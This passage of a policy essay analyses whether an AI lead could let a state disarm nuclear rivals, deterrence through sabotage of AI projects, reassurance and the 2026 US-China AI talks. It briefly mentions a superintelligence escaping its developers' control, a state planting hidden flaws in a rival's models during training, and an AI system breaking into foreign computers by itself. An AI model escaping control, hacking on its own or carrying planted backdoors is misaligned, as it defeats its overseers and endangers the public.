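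AI would also improve these tricks. The Modern War Institute essay describes false images inserted into satellite feeds, and underwater drones that change their signatures to imitate missile submarines. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon uses heavily, argues that combining the data well enough for a splendid first strike may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. The claim is strong, given that the problem's difficulty depends on how many sensors the attacker has and how careful the defender is.

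### Cutting the command links

An attacker might block the order to fire the weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. This is the hardest method to assess from outside, because the command networks are secret. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including early-warning satellites, radars, airborne command posts and bunkers. Some of the world's command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

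Pimpale expects AI to confuse and delay these networks rather than take them over. He notes that Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, has already found software vulnerabilities. He also notes that missiles fired from nearby submarines could arrive in about ten minutes. Leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the situation and order a response, so even a short delay could let an attack destroy their silos. Submarines at sea could wait much longer for orders.

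Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that much nuclear equipment is too simple to hack. A nuclear weapon can work without a computer, and the weapons are not connected to any network. Fearon suggests isolating the command systems more strictly and authenticating orders with random codes printed on paper. He adds that disabled communications would probably recover, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

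Disabling a rival's leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Such arrangements make attacking the command system less useful, but they also make it more likely that somebody will launch by mistake.

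### Stopping the missiles that survive

Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Israel's defence against the Iranian attack of April 2024 as evidence that missile defence can work. Israel and its allies stopped about 99 percent of some 300 drones and missiles, roughly half of which were slow drones. At that rate, three out of 300 nuclear missiles would still reach their targets.

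Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop. They cross between Russia or China and the United States in about 30 minutes, at up to 20 times the speed of sound. An attacker can add cheap decoys, because outside the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light balloon and it travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. Pimpale puts the American defence at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 percent of warheads, if the failures were independent. But 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 of the up to 200 warheads that a single submarine can carry, and there would still be a 37 percent chance that at least one of those 11 got through.

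Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to missile defence is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage. The country leading in AI could then afford perhaps 100,000 interceptors in space. It would need that many because interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so only a small share would be near the enemy's launch sites at any moment.

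Pimpale's figures do not fully support such a large fall in cost. The example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but elsewhere in the article he predicts a tenfold reduction, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. AI might largely automate both, and eliminating them would make the companies' work two or three times cheaper. Pimpale expects components to become cheaper as well, because much of their price also pays for engineering and because mass production would help. These further savings could be large, but they depend on factories as well as software.

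A rival can respond to missile defence with more missiles and decoys, or with missiles that change course in flight. It can also bypass the defence. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon thinks a desperate country might even smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory in advance. A perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to look for other delivery methods, some of which would be harder to monitor than missiles.

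### Two hundred launchers

To see how accurate a splendid first strike has to be, suppose a country has 200 launchers and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 200 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
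| 0.99 | 2 | 13 percent |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82 percent |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 98 percent |

An attacker that destroyed 99 percent of the launchers would probably still face retaliation. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a probability of about 0.99995 of destroying each launcher, or one failure in 20,000.

Missile defence means the attack doesn't have to be as reliable. If each launcher has one warhead and the defence stops 90 percent of the warheads that survive, an attack with a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher is as good as one with a 0.999 chance and no defence. This is why Pimpale says that missile defence is what makes the whole plan viable.

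The launchers' fates would probably not be independent, however. An attacker might calculate a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher by aiming two warheads at it, each with a 90 percent chance of success. If the misses are independent, both warheads miss 1 percent of the time. But if the first misses because the target is a decoy, the second will hit the same decoy. When most misses happen for this reason, the second warhead adds little and p stays close to 0.9.

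Failures that happen together can also make complete success more likely. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the attacker's tracking works perfectly and a 5 percent chance that the defender has found a way to fool it, in which case a fifth of the 200 launchers survive. The attacker still destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and two still survive on average. The chance that none survives is 95 percent, compared with 13 percent if the failures were independent, but when the attack fails, 40 launchers survive.

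More warheads would not raise that 95 percent, because they would go to the same wrong places. The attacker also has no good way to measure the remaining 5 percent, since the trick works only while the attacker is unaware of it.

### Could an attacker be sure enough?

Fearon's main argument is that a first strike would involve thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole of it against the real enemy. He does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt the system, or believe it and still refuse to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis.

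An attacker could test some parts of its plan in advance. It could follow a rival's submarines for months, checking its predictions whenever one returned to port, and try its interceptors against its own missiles and decoys. But it could not test its malware on the rival's command network without risking war, or find out beforehand how the rival's officers would behave under attack. Superintelligence might therefore remove much of the doubt about finding the rival's weapons, but much less of the doubt about destroying them all at once.

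Aschenbrenner argues that a superintelligence would not be limited to known methods. He imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones secretly sabotaging an arsenal, or some technology that deactivates nuclear weapons from a distance. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players invent rules as they go, since for any defence, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. He is right that such arguments cannot guide policy very well, but they have some value because new kinds of weapon have surprised experts before. The possibility of an unknown method is a reason to be somewhat less confident in deterrence, though it gives no basis for estimating how much less.

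Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast improvement in AI could change their conclusion. The danger depends on whether the leader in AI turns its lead into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. Covering the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield would take years, and rivals would see it. But better analysis of intelligence a country already collects could arrive suddenly and in secret, so rivals might not know to move their launchers or build more decoys.

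Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a large enough AI lead to build the systems it needed. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, the rival would have equally good AI long before the satellites and interceptors were ready. The plan works only if the lead grows or the rival cannot turn its own AI into weapons and countermeasures.

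Leaders also differ in what they will risk. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments, or countries already at war, might accept losing a city or two. He adds that accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection to attacking. But small warheads work only when the attacker knows exactly where the target is. If the attacker has to cover a large area where a launcher might be, it needs bigger weapons or many more of them, and more people die.

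Fearon has the stronger argument about a deliberate, unprovoked attack. Pimpale makes a good case that a large AI lead could make such an attack much less hopeless, but a leader would have to be exceptionally reckless to risk the country on it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, similarly concludes that a first strike would be possible with a large technological lead, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

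### Is a doubtful deterrent already weaker?

A country can lose influence long before anyone can disarm it, but nuclear strategists disagree about how much it matters to destroy only part of an arsenal. According to assured destruction, the dominant theory among academics, destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed a different approach, damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

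If damage limitation is right, a partly vulnerable arsenal gives less protection in a crisis. A threat of nuclear war over a small matter is hard to believe when both sides can destroy each other, but it becomes easier to believe when only the side making it expects to survive. Pimpale thinks a country that could carry out a successful first strike would have enormous bargaining power without launching one. It might build the necessary forces openly, hoping its rival would give in.

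The North Korean case suggests that this bargaining power has limits. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it stop the North Korean weapons programme. Kim Jong Un cares more about keeping power than Americans care about removing him, and a reasonable chance of hitting something valuable is enough to deter them. In the 200-launcher example, even the attacker with an 82 percent chance of destroying every launcher has an 18 percent chance of suffering retaliation, and very few foreign-policy goals are worth that risk.

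A doubtful deterrent would therefore probably still prevent an invasion but protect fewer of a country's other interests. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear weapons have never protected those interests well. American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk nuclear war over it. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AI race but kept its deterrent, it could still defend its own territory but not police the rest of the world. For instance, China might expand in the South China Sea without much fear of a nuclear response.

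The same forum post suggests that a patient leader could also weaken a rival gradually, or manipulate its decisions, so that no single move seemed worth a nuclear war. A firm response to the early steps would discourage this, but the rival would have to recognise them as part of such a strategy.

Doubt can also make accidental war more likely. A government that fears for its weapons has reason to launch sooner, give more officers the authority to fire, or rely on automatic warning systems. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz expects countries with less confidence in their second strike to take greater risks in adding AI to their nuclear systems. A future officer in Petrov's position might trust the AI, or might have been replaced by it. The Modern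 War Institute essay points out that uncertainty can also make an attack less likely, because an attacker who cannot tell real weapons from decoys has less reason to strike first. That helps when both sides are calm, but in a crisis each may worry that the other has become less cautious.

Leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that a government could go to war over a capability that did not exist, because it expected a rival to have it soon. If Pimpale's estimate is right, that government would have two to five years to stop its rival, and it might decide that attacking the AI project was safer than waiting for the missile shield.

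## Would rival states let one country get there first?

A country that expected a rival to become unbeatable would have a reason to attack while it still could, even if the rival had no plans to harm it. The rival could promise to behave well, but once it was strong enough, nobody could make it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides understand each other perfectly.

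Suppose the United States were about to build a superintelligence that could disarm China. Both governments would prefer a deal to a war. China might offer trade concessions, and the United States might promise to leave the Chinese government in power. But a year later the United States could demand more, and China would be unable to refuse, so China might prefer to act early.

Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Bertrand Russell's proposal to bomb the Soviet Union, and also that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. No state has launched a preventive attack on a great power that has them.

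### Attacking now or risking defeat later

A government deciding whether to attack has to compare the cost of attacking now with the danger of waiting. In a simple version, it should attack if

C < s × p × L

Here C is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation, s is the chance that the attack works, p is the probability that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage and use it to subjugate the attacker, and L is how bad that would be. An attack on an AI project usually only delays it, so the attack "works" if the delay lasts long enough for the attacker to catch up or negotiate.

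In this example, which uses invented numbers, losing independence counts as a harm of 100. The missile strikes have an expected harm of 20 because they carry a one-in-five chance of a war that would be just as bad.

| | Cyber sabotage | Missile strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Expected cost | 1 | 20 |
| Expected benefit if p is 15 percent | 3 | 9 |
| Expected benefit if p is 70 percent | 14 | 42 |

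A government that thought subjugation fairly unlikely would approve the sabotage and reject the strikes. If it thought subjugation likely, it would consider both worthwhile but prefer the strikes. So rivals could start sabotaging AI projects long before they were convinced that superintelligence was coming.

The leading country can try to change each part of the comparison. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides its options into protecting the project so that attacks fail, threatening retaliation so that attacking would do rivals more harm, and reassuring rivals so that they have less to fear.

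### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deadlock they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking sole dominance. Rivals would have reason to sabotage a state's attempt to build superintelligence whether it was going well or badly, because their survival could be threatened by a state that controlled a superintelligence or by a superintelligence that escaped control.

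To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres. States could then keep improving their AI, but slowly and at roughly the same pace.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for deterrence into three steps. China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. It would then have to take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, so the whole sequence is about 25 percent likely. These are one analyst's guesses,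 but they show how an argument can be plausible at every step and still probably fail. Even if each step were 80 percent likely, the total would only be about half.

Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

### Would rivals see the danger in time?

A country may become dangerously good at AI without any event as definite as a nuclear attack to mark the change. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr repeats an objection he made earlier with two colleagues, that no government is likely to have intelligence about a rival's AI that is reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because it would not know what level of progress should trigger one. The leading country could also expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single step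 seemed to justify a war.

The most obvious place to draw a line is the point at which AI starts to automate AI research, but that would happen gradually too. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, argues that states would have to draw the line earlier, because an intelligence explosion might leave them too little time to respond. But an earlier line would prohibit work that looked much less dangerous, so a threat to enforce it would be harder to believe.

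One reply is that a threat can deter even when its trigger isn't precisely defined. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that no NATO country would shoot one down. He also expects China to follow American progress closely, because American AI companies are poorly protected against spies. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give China time to react.

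The aircraft comparison is only partly reassuring, because radar shows where a jet is, while AI capabilities are much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about which country was ahead. A software explosion inside existing data centres would give rivals the most urgent reason for sabotage, but it would also be the hardest to detect.

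### Could they stop the project?

Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The leading country could also move its work to hardened underground sites or spread a training run across many places. If it reached superintelligence before an attack, it might be able to block the attack.

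Delaney replies that an attacker may not need to destroy everything, because computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that moving it would be slow and expensive, which would itself help the rival catch up. China might also insert hidden flaws into American models during training, or just claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to trust those models with weapons, which would make a military advantage hard to use.

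History suggests that sabotage delays a programme more reliably than it stops one. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran went on to install many more. Secrecy is another problem, because if the victim thinks a software bug made its training run fail, the sabotage slows the project without deterring anyone from trying again.

### Believable threats and escalation

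Delaney ranks the possible attacks from least to most severe: cyberattacks, unattributed damage to data centres, the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear attacks. The most extreme would be a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. China would be much less willing to carry out the more severe attacks, and a nuclear attack would also break its official promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

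The main weakness of MAIM is that the most credible threats, such as cyberattacks, are the least likely to stop a determined government, while those that would certainly stop it are hard to believe. Delaney answers that China could start with small attacks and escalate gradually, which would show it was serious and leave time to negotiate. This is plausible if both governments understand the signals. But China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might assume it was bluffing.

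They might also refuse to give in. Delaney thinks that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance through AI, and that China might agree to limit its own AI as part of a settlement. He recognises that American leaders might see a settlement as weakness. It would be especially hard to accept while Chinese companies were racing ahead.

Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could safely strike first, but under MAIM both would have to stay ready to do so, based on evidence that each would interpret differently. He and his colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

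Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering, keeping up in AI and making their societies harder to damage. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to see each other's data centres and attack them without killing many people, whereas Mazarr would disperse, harden and partly hide them. Hiding them would protect them from attack but also make rivals more suspicious.

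Which plan is better depends partly on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is right, MAIM would risk a war to prevent something that was not going to happen. If progress were sudden, his plan would leave the weaker country with little protection. He accepts that a single sharp threshold could change the situation.

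### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually say that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous, because rivals would have good reason to fight to prevent it. There is much less reason to race if the advantage would not be decisive.

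Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage would require a very rapid jump. Developers would also be most likely to lose control during such a jump. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. Even if that country avoided war and kept control of the system, it would have to deal with the enormous power of whoever ran it.

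Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions in which a country could race without much risk of war: its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they could win. They think such a large project would be almost impossible to keep secret. If rivals think they could win, the race is too close for any country to be sure of winning.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the others do. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the others do. Suppose a country values the four possible outcomes like this.

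| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

This country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an even chance that its rival will too. Inspections could give it that confidence. But if it valued racing while its rival held back at 5 instead of 3, it should race whatever it expected its rival to do. Inspections would then help only as part of an agreement that punished cheating.

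Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on whether winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. They are right that belief in a decisive advantage makes war and loss of control more serious dangers, but we can't infer from that belief how likely those dangers are. A government that thought it could control the system and that its rivals would never dare to attack might still prefer to win alone. The argument is much stronger against someone who thinks racing is safe because the prize is so large.

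Mutual restraint also requires a way to check that the other side is complying. Katzke and Futerman think this is possible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Both claims could be true, since inspectors might notice an enormous new data centre but be unable to tell what software was running in it. That would make a limit on large projects easier to check than a ban on military uses, unless progress came mainly from better algorithms running on existing chips.

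### The uncertain years before AGI

In the opening argument of the collection she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than its arrival. Governments that cannot tell what a rival's AI can do, or whether its purpose is defensive, tend to assume the worst. They can count missiles, but most AI progress is in private code, data and computing clusters. Companies also set much of the pace, so a government could mistake a company's commercial decision for a rival state's move.

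She therefore argues that faster development could be safer, provided governments could see enough of it. They could publish test results and track computing power and energy use. Once AGI existed, it might help each rival predict how a blockade or sanctions would affect the other, which could prevent some misunderstandings.

Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The example supports her claim that uncertainty is dangerous, but not her claim that the danger comes mostly before the new technology arrives. The crisis over Cuba came thirteen years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

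Speed and openness may also be hard to combine. Miles Brundage, who writes the opposing chapter, argues that competition makes companies cut corners. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held back finished models for many months. By 2025, the outside testing they described usually lasted a few days to a few weeks. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Similarly, a government in a hurry might be reluctant to show its rivals what it was building.

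Even accurate information could make war more likely if it showed that a rival was about to become unbeatable. Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed, but openness works best when neither country is far ahead.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

The United States might reduce the danger by convincing other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026) study how in *Demonstrating Restraint* and find two difficulties. The United States might lose much by breaking a promise today but little by breaking it later, once AI has made the country far richer and less dependent on others. Its leaders may also change, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as they realise what they could do.

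Most ordinary signals do not overcome these problems. A president could promise that the United States would respect every country's sovereignty, expecting to lose the public's trust if he broke his word. But voters might not punish him for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country seemed to gain from it. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack.

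Patell and Guest see more promise in what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make the attack difficult or impossible instead of just embarrassing. The United States could write respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI models behave. Delaney describes a strong version in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a new AI without that restriction. Rivals would need a way to check that the rules were in place, and the United States might not want to accept such strict limits. Other ideas, such as systems that automatically lose their abilities over time, depend on technology that does not exist yet.

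Even imperfect reassurance, however, might be enough to make an attack not worth the risk. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that it would use it for conquest. If the rival thinks each of these has a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, it would put the danger of conquest at 12.5 percent. If American promises reduced the chance of the third to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 5 percent. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, and then the promises would only have to last until it did.

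The opposite strategy is to prepare to act against a rival that gets there first. The CNAS recommendation to reverse engineer or steal a Chinese AGI is a fairly mild example. Such preparations would be useful if reassurance failed, but could undermine it if the rival found out.

Many Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest reply that the purpose is to protect the United States from a very destructive war, and that the country sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. Leaving AI to private companies would not be enough to reassure anyone. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as evidence of American state power.

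### What Beijing appears to believe

Chinese leaders do not appear to think they are about to lose a decisive race. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Delaney says influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to it.

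Public statements fit this picture. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also proposed a shared open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Russia. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

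These statements are weak evidence of what Xi believes, since a government that planned to race or to sabotage its rivals would have good reason to talk about cooperation. China's chip purchases may be better evidence. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced chips Nvidia can sell it under licence, while it tried to develop its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power within two years would probably buy every chip it could. But Bessent has an interest in portraying American policy as successful, and China may be ordering few chips because it worries about depending on American suppliers.

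If Chinese leaders do not expect a decisive moment, they have little reason to attack American data centres now. MAIM would then do little to restrain the United States, and Katzke and Futerman's first exception would apply, since a country can race more safely when its rivals do not think the race will be decisive. This could change quickly if American progress accelerated, and China might then have little time to choose a careful response.

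### The talks of 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to discuss AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed to reporters (South China Morning Post, 2026). The Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described the new talks as the first under Trump's administration.

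In September, Xi went to Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry added that they would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

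Such a channel could be useful if an AI system broke into foreign computers by itself, or if an accident at a data centre looked like sabotage. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, notes that the channel had no starting date and the two sides had not specified which incidents it would cover or what they would tell each other.

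Trump made clear he did not intend to slow down. He told reporters after the summit that the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that he did not want to "open it up". The remark was probably meant for an American audience, but it would worry a Chinese official who took superintelligence seriously.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The official Chinese account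 was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, as saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

The idea had a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how it would work. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a system that requires an officer's approval can use almost the same software as one that does not.

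Trump has described the wider aims in different ways. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He may think a deal with China is consistent with opposing global rules, but he has not said what the guardrails are.

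None of the announced agreements limits how capable an AI system either country may build. Bessent said the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition", and that the United States must stay ahead. The talks might therefore help the two governments avoid an accidental war without removing the motive for a preventive one. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

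## Could AI let a weaker state offset a stronger one?

A state that cannot stop a stronger rival's AI project through agreement or sabotage might still use AI to make up for having fewer soldiers, factories or weapons. The United States twice used new technology this way against larger Soviet forces, and its defence planners call it an offset strategy.

### Two American offsets

In 1953 the Eisenhower administration chose not to match the Soviet army in Europe tank for tank. *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) lists among the reasons the cost of the Korean War, the distance reinforcements would have to travel, and the reluctance of NATO allies to rearm fully. The administration instead threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, which was much cheaper. According to CNAS (2014), this worked until the Soviet Union had a credible second strike and then nuclear parity. After that,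 it was hard to believe that the United States would risk its own destruction to defend Western Europe. The Diplomat's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* (2014) dates the decline of American nuclear primacy from the 1960s, so this first offset lasted perhaps 10 to 20 years.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union also had about three times as many conventional weapons, according to former defence secretary William Perry, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes*. The second offset, which defence secretary Harold Brown developed in 1977, relied on guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors, so that a few accurate weapons could replace many inaccurate ones. The armed forces also had to change how they planned to fight and expand their headquarters to handle more information about targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* estimates that the full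 benefits took most of 20 years to appear. They were obvious in Iraq in 1991, and the advantage lasted for decades after the Cold War, though by 2018 Hasik thought China had more guided missiles than the United States.

The second offset probably lasted longer because it was harder to copy. The Soviet Union could build a bomb with one crash programme, but building large numbers of accurate weapons required a microelectronics industry, and the Soviet one never matched America's. AI resembles both cases, because the chips are extremely hard to make but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it in minutes.

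The United States was richer than the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, so neither case involved a weak country overcoming a strong one. The United States used its strength in technology to make up for a shortage of troops in one region. The third offset strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in 2014, applied the same idea to AI and autonomous weapons. Hasik doubted that the United States would keep its lead in these fields, because private companies do much of the best work and rivals can buy many of the same products.

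### Who has the chips, electricity and people

Computing power is the most unequally distributed of the things AI needs. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much. Segal's figures for May 2025 implied a ratio of five to one. The estimates are from different dates, and the figure of 16 compares what leading companies can use, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, whereas Segal's compares clusters by country.

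China struggles to make advanced chips because it cannot buy ASML's best lithography machines or enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese-made memory went into only about 16 percent of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produced in 2026. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese chips were improving on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. 80,000 Hours expects that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will still come from American chips by the end of 2027.

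China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Segal says it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that neither advantage makes up for the shortage of chips. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't replace chips China doesn't have. Many of the researchers also leave. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much.

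Other countries have far less. In 2024, by Segal's count, the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

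| Models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | General capability | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | Five fields, including coding and science | About 8 months |
| Leading open-weight, January to September 2025 (AISI) | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
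| Leading open-weight, mid-2026 (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Some tests make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A small difference in scores can still represent many months of work, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on a set of difficult science questions, but on an unpublished programming test they scored 44 and 78 percent.

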